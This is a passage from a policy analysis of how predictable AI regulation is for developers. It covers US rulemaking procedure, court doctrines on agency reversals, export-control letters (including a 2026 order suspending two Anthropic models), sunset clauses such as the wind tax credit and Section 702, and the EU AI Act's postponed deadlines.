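The same slowness helps companies plan. They can read a proposed rule months before it binds them and expect the final version to resemble it, because courts strike down final rules that are not a "logical outgrowth" of what the agency proposed. An agency also has to follow these steps to repeal a rule. The resulting delay is similar to the one Kydland and Prescott wanted for changes to economic policy, which made the developer in the earlier example more willing to invest.

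Congress can undo a new rule much faster. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both houses can cancel a recent rule by simple majority if the President agrees, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar one without a new statute. Rules that an administration finishes in its last few months are the most likely to be canceled this way, so a developer has reason to be wary of investing based on them until the next Congress's time to cancel them has passed.

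### When agencies can skip the comments

An agency can skip the comment period, the waiting period or both for "good cause", which means that following them would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted this justification for a rule that let aviation officials revoke the licences of pilots they considered a security risk, although the rule was issued in 2003, well after the September 11 attacks. But courts read the exception narrowly. In 2022 a district judge struck down the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because health officials had not justified skipping the comment period.

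Agencies still use the exception often. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 GAO survey that found agencies issued about a third of their rules without prior notice. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that one agency used the exception for decades to set weekly limits on farm produce sales, because officials couldn't predict the weather and the market a month ahead. An AI regulator might argue that it can't predict next month's models either. But the growers knew that a new limit was coming every week, whereas AI developers wouldn't know when to expect a change.

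Rules on military or foreign affairs are exempt from notice and comment, and Mark and Scher think AI licensing might qualify. In October 2023, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule that stopped the sale of certain advanced AI chips to China, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

Congress can also write a faster procedure into a statute, by setting a deadline or by letting the agency issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public comments on it. Developers would probably get the least warning just after a sudden change in AI, because an agency could most easily claim an emergency then.

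### Explaining a change of mind

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary and capricious". Three Supreme Court cases establish how this standard applies to an agency that reverses itself.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must justify repealing a rule much as it must justify adopting one. The Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, then cancelled the order in 1981, after President Reagan took office. It reasoned that carmakers would mostly choose automatic belts that people could easily detach. The Court found the cancellation arbitrary because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency can't ignore an important part of the problem or give an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

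This did not make car safety rules stable. The Court counted about 60 official notices, through which the department had imposed, amended, withdrawn, reimposed and again withdrawn the requirement.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stop tolerating isolated swear words on television. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old. It must give a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old one. When the case returned in 2012, the Court threw out the FCC's findings against Fox because the FCC hadn't announced the stricter policy when the broadcasts aired, so Fox had no fair notice of it.

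In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court reviewed the Trump administration's attempt to end DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the US as children live and work there. The Court agreed that the department had the power to end the programme, but set the decision aside because officials had not considered how much people had come to rely on it.

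A developer that had built a testing laboratory to an agency's specification could use these cases by telling the agency during the comment period how much it had spent and why. A court might then reject a repeal that ignored this. But an agency that openly weighs the developer's loss and decides that something else matters more will often win, so the cases protect investors much better against a careless hold-up than a deliberate one.

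They also do little to stop an agency from choosing not to enforce a rule. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have mostly declined to review such decisions. An agency can therefore relax a testing requirement without changing its text by no longer penalising violations, and it doesn't have to publish a proposal, take comments or give reasons. This leaves a developer less protected when an agency suddenly stops holding its rivals to an existing requirement than when the agency suddenly imposes a new one.

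### Who decides what the statute means

Until 2024, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference also required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. A new administration could therefore adopt a different reasonable interpretation, and courts had to accept that too. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), where Chief Justice Roberts complained that *Chevron* had left people who plan around agency action "in an eternal fog of uncertainty". Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only if it persuades them.

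This should make some rules more stable, because once a court has settled the best reading of a statute, the next administration can't simply choose another. But the change also makes definitions harder to update. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates this with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had regulated "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided that these included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower was not small. A court upheld the department's definition in 2011 under *Chevron*. Today the manufacturers would probably find it easier to win, because Congress never expressly told the department to define the term.

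A statute that regulated "frontier models" without saying who could update the definition would invite similar lawsuits, and developers might wait years to learn whether a new threshold was valid. If the statute clearly lets an agency set the number, *Loper Bright* changes little. But that power might not let the agency replace training compute with another measure, which was the problem with MTOPS. Congress could grant a broader power, though a very broad one might exceed constitutional limits on delegation.

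Old rules have become less secure too. A few days after *Loper Bright*, the Court decided in *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* that the six-year limit for challenging a rule starts when the rule first harms the person who sues. An AI company founded in 2030 could therefore challenge a rule from 2026 that its older competitors had long accepted. To estimate how long a rule will last, developers now have to predict court rulings as well as elections, which were the main uncertainty under *Chevron*.

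### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing down particular websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC kept reversing itself on these rules even though it followed the procedure every time, which is evidence against the view that procedure makes rules stable.

The dispute turned on whether broadband was a "telecommunications service", which the FCC could regulate somewhat like the telephone, or an "information service", which it mostly could not. Congress did not change the relevant words, but the FCC changed its reading of them each time control of the White House changed hands:

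- In February 2015, under President Obama, it classed broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted net neutrality rules.
- In December 2017, under President Trump, it reclassified broadband and repealed them.
- In April 2024, under President Biden, it restored the 2015 approach.

The FCC's commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines all three times. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the 2015 rules and then most of the 2017 repeal, because both readings of the law were reasonable under *Chevron*. The comment process did not settle much either. The FCC received more than 22 million comments before the 2017 vote, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

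Another appeals court suspended the 2024 rules before they took effect. In January 2025 it struck them down, citing *Loper Bright* and ruling that broadband was an information service. Unless the Supreme Court overturns that ruling or Congress changes the law, a future FCC will find it very hard to revive the rules. The courts ended the cycle by taking the decision away from the agency, which made federal policy more predictable, whether or not it is good policy. Internet providers are still regulated in California, which passed its own net neutrality law in 2018 that the courts let stand.

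Notice and comment did slow the reversals. The 2015 rules took effect in June 2015 and the repeal in June 2018, almost seventeen months after President Trump took office. Internet providers could expect the repeal from the day of the election. An AI developer in their position would have had time to finish many of its existing projects, but little reason to start a laboratory that would take ten years to pay for itself. The procedure made each change predictable about a year ahead, but it did not make anyone's commitment to the policy credible.

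### Orders, letters and export controls

The best-known American rules on frontier AI did not last as long as the 2015 net neutrality rules.

President Biden signed his order on AI, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. Its reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher consider this a weak legal basis, but nobody challenged the order in court. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports routine, but had not finished it. Developers could predict the repeal because the order was not a credible commitment. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal it.

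The AI diffusion rule lasted an even shorter time. Commerce published it in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It divided countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. It also controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

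Commerce could act this fast because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts its export controls from the APA's notice-and-comment requirements and ordinary court review. A chipmaker harmed by a sudden reversal therefore can't rely on *State Farm* or *Regents*.

Commerce can even require a licence without issuing a public rule. According to Just Security, the 2018 act lets it privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has fairly regularly done this by letter for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the published limits. Nvidia lost about $4.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments that quarter. In July the government told Nvidia that it would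 grant licences after all, and in December President Trump said the company could sell China a much more powerful chip, the H200. Nvidia's loss resembles the hold-up of the developer that builds its facility to a published specification.

On 12 June 2026 Commerce used a letter of this kind on AI models themselves. The letter ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic therefore switched off both models for all customers. It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, though it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls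 this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

Anthropic had an interest in describing the order as baseless, and the government may have known things it did not share. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. A more skeptical essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objected that the letter targeted the models as a whole and did not specify which controlled items their answers might release. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

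A developer could hardly have planned for this order, whoever was right about the danger. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others, but this gave it no warning. The company also didn't know what it would have to do to get the order lifted. Anthropic and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, both responded by asking for a statute. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

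| Measure | How the government made it | How long it lasted | How the government undid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 net neutrality rules | Full rulemaking | 36 months | Another full rulemaking |
| Executive Order 14110 | President's signature | 15 months | President's signature |
| AI diffusion rule | Published rule, with comments afterwards | 4 months | Announcement that officials would not enforce it |
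| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Private letter | 3 months | Assurance that it would grant licences |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Private letter | 18 days | Commerce decision |

The measures made with the least procedure also disappeared fastest. But all five were reversed, so they don't show how often such measures survive. For example, presidents of both parties have kept Executive Order 12866, which has governed White House review of new rules since 1993. Governments also tend to use letters for problems they expect to be temporary. Procedure probably matters most when the parties disagree about the policy, as they do about much of AI.

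### Updating the EU and Californian thresholds

A legislature can avoid some of these problems by saying in the statute who may change a rule and how. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for the European Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act, and Article 97 sets the procedure. The Commission consults experts from each member state, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public feedback. After the Commission adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this to six.

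Either Parliament or the Council can veto the change on its own, but neither can amend it. A veto requires a majority of all members in Parliament, including those absent, or a qualified majority in the Council. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically.

A developer can therefore expect a few months' warning of a new threshold. It can't foresee whether the threshold will rise or fall, and the Act doesn't limit the size of the change. Article 97 doesn't guarantee any further delay once the objection period ends, so a developer might start training a model below the threshold and find that it is above the new one by release. The developer could then try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, a defence that Maldonado describes, but it would already have paid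 for the training. The veto is a better safeguard against unpopular changes than against technical ones that few members of Parliament have noticed.

California's SB 1047 would have given developers a firmer limit, because the agency that updated its compute thresholds could not have changed its cost thresholds of $100 million for training a model and $10 million for fine-tuning an existing one. Developers would have calculated these costs from average cloud prices at the start of training. A company planning to spend $50 million on training a new model would have known before starting that no regulation could bring the model within that part of the definition. A company planning to spend $500 million would have had much less certainty, because the bill did not limit how far the agency could move the compute threshold. Inaction by the agency would not have created uncertainty, because the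 original thresholds would have stayed in force.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so its updating power never took effect. His veto message called adaptability "critical", but the law he signed a year later, SB 53, is harder to adapt. The California Department of Technology must reassess the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. Among other things, the department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover its model.

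Developers in California can therefore count on the threshold of 10^26 operations until legislators vote to change it. An ordinary Californian statute takes effect on 1 January of the following year, which usually gives developers a few months' notice on top of the time the bill spends in the legislature. A published recommendation may also tell them what is coming, but they can't be sure legislators will act on it. If the compute needed to train dangerous models falls quickly and legislators do nothing, the rule will stay predictable but miss a growing number of those models.

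### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines fixed limits with a good deal of delegated power. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, promised developers "clear rules of the road" when he introduced it as H.R. 9925 in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text was still unsettled in August, when another member, Suhas Subramanyam, was trying to add provisions on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

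The July text gives most of the rulemaking power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to use notice and comment. The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue and spending levels that determine which developers have the heaviest duties. A review would take place at least every two years, and the Under Secretary would have to publish the decision and the reasons for it. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and apply only to duties that arose after that.

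A developer below the threshold would know that no official could extend the law to it. In the delegation model's terms, the bill sets a floor for the threshold but no ceiling. Congress would be guarding against a regulator who wanted to cover too many models. But if algorithms keep improving, some dangerous models will need less than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could not extend the law to them. A power only to raise the threshold would have suited the supercomputer controls better.

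Developers above the threshold would know less, because their duties would depend on three sets of rules that the Under Secretary would have to finish within 180 days of the bill becoming law. These would set minimum requirements for frontier safety frameworks, create a licensing system for outside verifiers, and define when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger new duties. Two full OIRA reviews and a 30-day comment period would take 210 days even if the drafts were ready on the first day. Mark and Scher note that a deadline this tight can implicitly exempt an agency from OIRA review. The Under Secretary might also claim good cause to skip the comment period, though Van Arsdale and Frazier caution that a deadline alone is not enough to establish it.

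Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework within a year of the bill becoming law. If the minimum requirements came out on time, developers would have about six months to adapt. If the Under Secretary worked at the Department of Transportation's average pace, developers would have to publish their frameworks about six months before they knew the minimum requirements. They could start from the list of topics in the bill, such as cybersecurity and risk thresholds, but wouldn't know how strict the rules on each topic would be. The penalty for a violation could reach $1 million a day.

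The Under Secretary would also have to review the framework requirements at least once a year and could change them whenever it seemed appropriate. The 180-day delay applies only to the coverage thresholds. A developer would therefore get more warning of a change that released it from the law than of a change to the required contents of its safety programme, even though the required contents matter more to a company deciding whether to build a laboratory.

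The biggest developers would have to hire an outside verifier to assess whether their safety measures were adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that. Verifiers would face an unusual risk, because they would lose their licences if advances in technology made their methods obsolete. This rule is reasonable, since an outdated inspection protects nobody, but it makes investing in a method riskier. The bill asks applicants to explain how their methods will keep up, so a firm could at least propose its own schedule of updates.

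The bill also offers an alternative to the letter Anthropic received. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes how the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Each order would have to include the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

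A developer still couldn't predict an emergency, but it would know how long an order could last and what would end it. Under these rules, the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might have come just as suddenly, since the Secretary could skip advance notice if the danger were urgent enough, but Anthropic would have learned the reasons. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit applies only to that ground, so Commerce could perhaps still send an export-control letter if it described the danger as an ordinary threat to national security.

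## Expiry dates, scheduled reviews and postponed deadlines

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against a model would expire after 45 or 90 days, so the developer could at least plan for its end. Legislatures also put dates on whole laws. A date helps people plan only if they can predict what will happen when it arrives, which depends partly on what happens if the legislature does nothing.

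| Type of date | If the legislature does nothing | Who needs to win a vote | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The law ends | People who want to keep it | Section 702, a US surveillance law |
| Scheduled review | The law continues unchanged | People who want to change it | California's yearly reassessment of SB 53's definitions |
| Delayed start | The law begins to apply | People who want to stop or postpone it | The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems |

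### The case for temporary laws

These defaults matter because the House, the Senate and the President can each usually block a new statute, whether it would repeal a permanent law or renew a temporary one. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) traces this argument to the first Congress. Elbridge Gerry warned there that, without an expiry date, a President or a single house could keep a tax law in force against everyone else's wishes.

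A sunset clause also makes legislators look at a law again when they know more about the problem. Gersen thinks this is most useful for newly recognised risks. After a frightening event, the public may overestimate the danger and legislators may be unable to resist demands to act. A temporary law lets them respond without committing for decades to what might be an overreaction. Gersen therefore recommends a presumption in favour of temporary laws for such risks, which seem to include many AI risks.

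But legislators don't always use what they learn. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it hardly affected hiring. Congress did let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen concludes that renewal is neither automatic nor reliably well informed. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

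Companies may also behave differently because a law is temporary. They rush to collect a benefit before the deadline, but if the law requires expensive changes, they may do as little as possible and hope it lapses. Legislators who judge such laws by these responses will overrate the benefits and underrate the requirements. For example, if Congress required safety testing for three years, developers might choose cheap tests that found few problems, and Congress might then conclude that testing was not worth renewing.

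Suppose a testing facility costs 100 and is worth 30 a year to a developer while the rule applies. Ignoring interest, the developer needs three years and four months to recover the cost. Under a three-year rule, it won't build the facility unless it expects a renewal. Under a five-year rule, only developers that build in the first 20 months can be sure of recovering their money, and those that build in the remaining 40 months depend on renewal. If Congress always decided on renewal two years before the deadline, that uncertain period would shrink to 16 months. So when a legislature decides on renewal can matter as much as how long the law lasts.

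### Lobbying at each renewal

Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to ask for changes. Gersen doubts that this necessarily increases total lobbying, because a three-year law is worth less to an interest group than a permanent one. But because temporary laws cost less to lobby for, they may attract smaller groups that couldn't afford to compete over permanent ones. He calls such estimates "highly speculative".

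Viswanathan's New York University Law Review article on taxes is more critical of sunset clauses. He argues that legislators use them to get around budget limits and pass what are really permanent laws, and that the resulting uncertainty lets legislators extract favours from lobbyists who want a renewal.

Repeated dealings let legislators punish lobbyists later for misleading claims, which might make lobbyists more honest. But that didn't happen with terrorism insurance, the main case that Gersen studied. After the September 11 attacks, insurers asked the government to share their losses from future attacks. They told Congress that private markets could insure natural disasters but not terrorism, although insurers had spent years asking for similar federal help with natural disasters. Congress passed a three-year programme in 2002 and renewed it in 2005, with higher thresholds for federal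 help and another expiry date.

Some sunset clauses hardly affect planning because everyone expects a renewal. According to the Tax Policy Center, Congress extended a "temporary" tax credit for research 16 times in 33 years, so a company could reasonably plan on another extension. But the more confident companies are about renewal, the less pressure the expiry date puts on legislators to reconsider the law.

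### Wind farms and the tax credit

The US tax credit for wind power is an example of a policy companies couldn't count on. It pays a wind farm's owner for each unit of electricity the farm produces in its first ten years. For a long time, a farm qualified only if it was running before a deadline. Between 1999 and 2004, Congress let the credit expire three times and renewed it retroactively some months later each time, according to *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012), an article from EIA, the federal energy statistics agency.

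Missing a deadline was expensive. In the early 2000s the credit was worth 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt (MW) wind farm running at a third of its capacity on average would have earned about $5 million a year from it, or over $50 million in ten years. Developers rushed to finish before each deadline, and construction collapsed afterwards:

| Year | New US wind capacity (MW) | Timing |
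|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43 | Year after a deadline |
| 2001 | 1,696 | Deadline on 31 December |
| 2002 | 410 | Year after a deadline |
| 2003 | 1,687 | Deadline on 31 December |
| 2004 | 389 or 480 | Year after a deadline |
| 2012 | 13,131 | Deadline on 31 December |
| 2013 | 1,087 | Year after a deadline |

Wind installations fell by about three quarters in 2002 and again in 2004, and by 92% in 2013. The figures for 2000 and 2002 come from *Blowing It*, an article in the electrical trade magazine EC&M, and those for 2001 and 2003 come from the trade magazine Windtech International. For 2004, EC&M gives 480 MW and Windtech International gives 389 MW. The figures for 2012 and 2013 come from the American Clean Power Association's *The Latest Wind Energy Information*.

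Much of each drop in construction was a change in timing, because developers who hurried to finish in December had fewer projects left for the next year. The industry built about 2,100 MW in 2001–2002 and about the same in 2003–2004, so the deadline may have moved more construction than it prevented. State requirements for renewable power also affected these totals, and EIA attributes part of the growth to them.

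The 2013 slump happened even though the credit was available for almost the whole year. Congress renewed it on 2 January, but manufacturers and other suppliers had already slowed in the months before, as Wind Systems' *AWEA Report* describes. The renewal also let projects qualify if they started construction in 2013, so developers no longer needed to finish that year. Installations recovered to 4,850 MW in 2014, according to Inside Climate News' *Wind Industry, Riding Tax-Credit Rollercoaster, Reports Year of Growth* (2015), still far below the 2012 peak.

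In *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment*, Barradale questions the usual conclusion that these slumps prove wind farms weren't viable without the credit. A developer who expects Congress to restore a subsidy has good reason to wait for it, even if the project would be profitable without it. A permanent repeal might therefore have reduced construction less than a temporary lapse did, because developers would have had no reason to wait.

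A wind farm that met the deadline received the credit for ten years, even if Congress let it lapse for new projects. Spain, by contrast, cut payments to existing plants. American wind developers knew what each finished farm would earn, but turbine manufacturers had no such assurance because their income depended on new orders. Barradale notes that starting up and winding down are expensive for the industry and that the cycle deters long-term investment. If a temporary AI law let developers keep the benefits of facilities they had already built, audit firms could be in much the same position as the turbine manufacturers.

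An end date known in advance can also cause a rush. Congress later wrote a gradual phaseout of the wind credit into law, and EIA expected the phaseout to drive an increase in new capacity in 2019. But suppliers could plan for this rush, which they couldn't do when Congress was deciding the credit's future at the last minute.

### Surveillance and cybersecurity laws

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. Congress created the power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years. Its opponents want the government to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages, and each expiry date gives them leverage.

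In April 2026 they held out for this change, and Congress extended the law by only ten days, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), written for a group that campaigns for the warrant rule. Congress later extended it until 12 June. Attempts at another temporary extension then failed with opposition from both parties (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026), and the law lapsed.

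Surveillance continued despite the lapse, because a special court approves the scope of the collection for a year at a time and the law lets the government keep collecting until that approval runs out. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the court gave its latest approval in March 2026, and that companies still have to hand over data. March 2027, when that approval runs out, may therefore be the more important date. The effect of the lapse wasn't obvious even to people who follow the law closely, and CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported a debate about what it meant.

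*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that in November Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner were trying to restore the power before the newly elected Congress took office. Three earlier renewals had made a fourth look likely, as the research credit's record did, but they were a poor predictor.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has a less controversial purpose, which is to protect companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government and one another. It originally ran for ten years, until 30 September 2025. Congress has since let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and has repeatedly revived it through short-term spending bills. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap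 funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that one of these bills moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. In early December, the law was less than a week from expiring.

Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the 2015 cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A supporter of the law in 2015 could hardly have predicted this dispute. When a law has to be renewed, people who don't object to it can still delay the renewal to get something else.

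The act continues to protect information that companies shared before it lapsed, so a bank doesn't have to worry that an expiry will expose it to lawsuits over last year's warnings. But even with ten years' notice of the first expiry date, the bank can't know whether warnings it shares next month will be protected, which makes it harder to justify hiring staff and building systems to share them.

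### A three-year block on state AI laws

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026 would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. If the block took effect in January 2027, everyone would know that it was due to end in January 2030. By then, the US would have elected another President and another Congress.

Developers could plan most confidently for work that yields returns within the three years. They could train and release several generations of models without having to follow new state rules on how to build them. But a developer deciding in 2028 whether to build a testing facility would have to guess which rules would apply in 2030. By then, Congress might have renewed the block, replaced it with federal requirements or let it expire.

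If the block expired, the state laws it had suspended could take effect again at once. Federal preemption normally makes a state law unenforceable but doesn't repeal it. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), for example, the Supreme Court held that Louisiana's insolvency law came back into operation after Congress repealed the federal bankruptcy law that had suspended it. Unless the final text said otherwise, any blocked parts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could become enforceable again without another vote. A developer that had dismantled its compliance programme would have to rebuild it, so developers might do better to keep at least their records and key staff during the block.

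States would face a similar problem. They could spend the three years drafting laws to take effect when the block ended, if the federal text allowed it, but a renewal would waste that work. A state agency would also find it hard to keep AI specialists whose main job was to prepare for powers it might never get.

The sunset clause would favour the states in one respect. To keep the block, developers would need the House, the Senate and the President to agree to a renewal, while the states would need only one of them to refuse. Under a permanent block, the states would need all three to agree to a repeal. The sunset clause should therefore encourage developers to accept some federal safety requirements in exchange for a renewal.

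But the cybersecurity law suggests that Congress might instead extend the block for a few weeks or months at a time. State laws could then take effect again during a short lapse and be blocked once more. If Congress renewed the block retroactively, as it did with the wind credit, a developer that had hurried to comply with the revived laws would have wasted money. A clause delaying the return of state laws until a year after the block ended would give developers and states time to prepare, whatever Congress decided at the deadline.

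### The EU postpones its own deadline

The EU AI Act, which became law in August 2024, set a start date for each group of duties. Most duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, would apply from 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, would apply from 2 August 2027. Companies therefore had two or three years to prepare.

The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the AI Act's technical standards, and some member states were slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission therefore proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Commission argued that applying the duties without standards, guidance and working authorities would raise companies' costs and make compliance harder.

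Under the Commission's first proposal, once the Commission had confirmed that adequate standards or other support were available, companies would have had six months to comply for high-risk uses such as recruitment and twelve months for AI in regulated products. If it never gave that confirmation, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

This was a trigger with a final deadline, much like those that supporters of limited discretion recommend. It would have guaranteed companies some time to work with the finished standards. But a company couldn't have known the start date until the Commission decided, and might then have had only six months to comply. The Commission would have had to judge what counted as adequate support, and companies that helped write the standards would have had a reason to work slowly.

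The European Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, arguing that these gave companies more certainty. They made the Commission's final deadlines the start dates, which gave recruitment software and other high-risk uses 16 more months and AI in regulated products 12 more. According to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review, the amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place, so it affected frontier developers much less than companies that build or use AI for particular purposes.

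Until the amendment passed, the August deadline was still the law. A company that needed eight months to prepare had to start by early December 2025, about two weeks after the Commission had proposed a delay. It might spend money too early if it started then, but it would break the law if it waited and the amendment stalled.

The companies that prepared on time lost some of their advantage. If compliance costs 100 to set up and the interest rate is 10%, a competitor that delays this spending by 16 months saves about 12, plus 16 months of running costs. The competitor can also build its system to the finished standards, while the early company may have to redo some work. The Act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. The delay therefore gave unprepared companies another 16 months to release products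 that might never have to comply.

Early preparation wasn't necessarily wasted, since good records and testing can help a company satisfy customers or defend itself in court. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much companies spent preparing for the August 2026 deadline or how much of that work they can still use. The loss of trust is equally hard to measure, but a company that prepared early this time has less reason to prepare early for the December 2027 deadline.

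The case resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, because the argument for a delay grew stronger the fewer companies were ready. But enforcing the original date would have punished some companies for lacking standards that others had failed to write. The delay may therefore have been the right decision in 2026, even though it made the next deadline less credible. A legislature that wants people to believe its start date has to make sure that the work companies depend on, such as standards, is finished in time.

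The AI Act gave the Commission no power to move the start dates by delegated act, so Parliament and the Council had to pass an amendment through ordinary legislation. The change took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force, less than half the US Department of Transportation's average of 1.5 years for making a rule. A date in a statute is therefore not necessarily harder to change than one in an agency's rule. If the standards are late again in 2027, Parliament and the Council will be able to grant another delay, and they will have a recent example of how quickly they can do it.

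## Whether regulators with discretion are captured

Companies that weren't ready for the EU's August 2026 deadline gained from the delay and would gain from another. Whenever officials can change a rule, the companies it covers have a reason to press for changes that suit them. Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Critics of flexible rules think discretion makes capture more likely, because a company only has to win over a few officials rather than a majority of legislators. If they are right, developers might find a flexible rule quite predictable, since it would usually change in their favour, but the public could not rely on it.

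An agency can listen to a company, and even agree with it, without being captured. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. They consider some industry involvement desirable because regulators need the companies' technical knowledge.

### How companies influence regulators

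That need for knowledge is one way regulators become captured. A regulator may have to ask a developer what its new model can do, and the developer chooses which test results to share. The developer can also send more technical material than a small agency can check. Dickinson thinks AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly and a few companies hold most of the expertise and resources.

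Career prospects can also lead to capture, because an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel points out that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. That pay gap also gives the specialists they do recruit a strong reason to leave for industry later.

Companies can also give money, though campaign donations go to politicians, not agency staff. Finally, officials may come to share an industry's outlook because they respect its leaders or move in the same circles. This kind of influence is the hardest to prove because it looks the same as honest agreement. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies, "They can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He opposed a moratorium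 on AI development because he feared America would lose its lead over China. Industry may have persuaded him, or he may have reached this view himself.

### Why narrower powers might help

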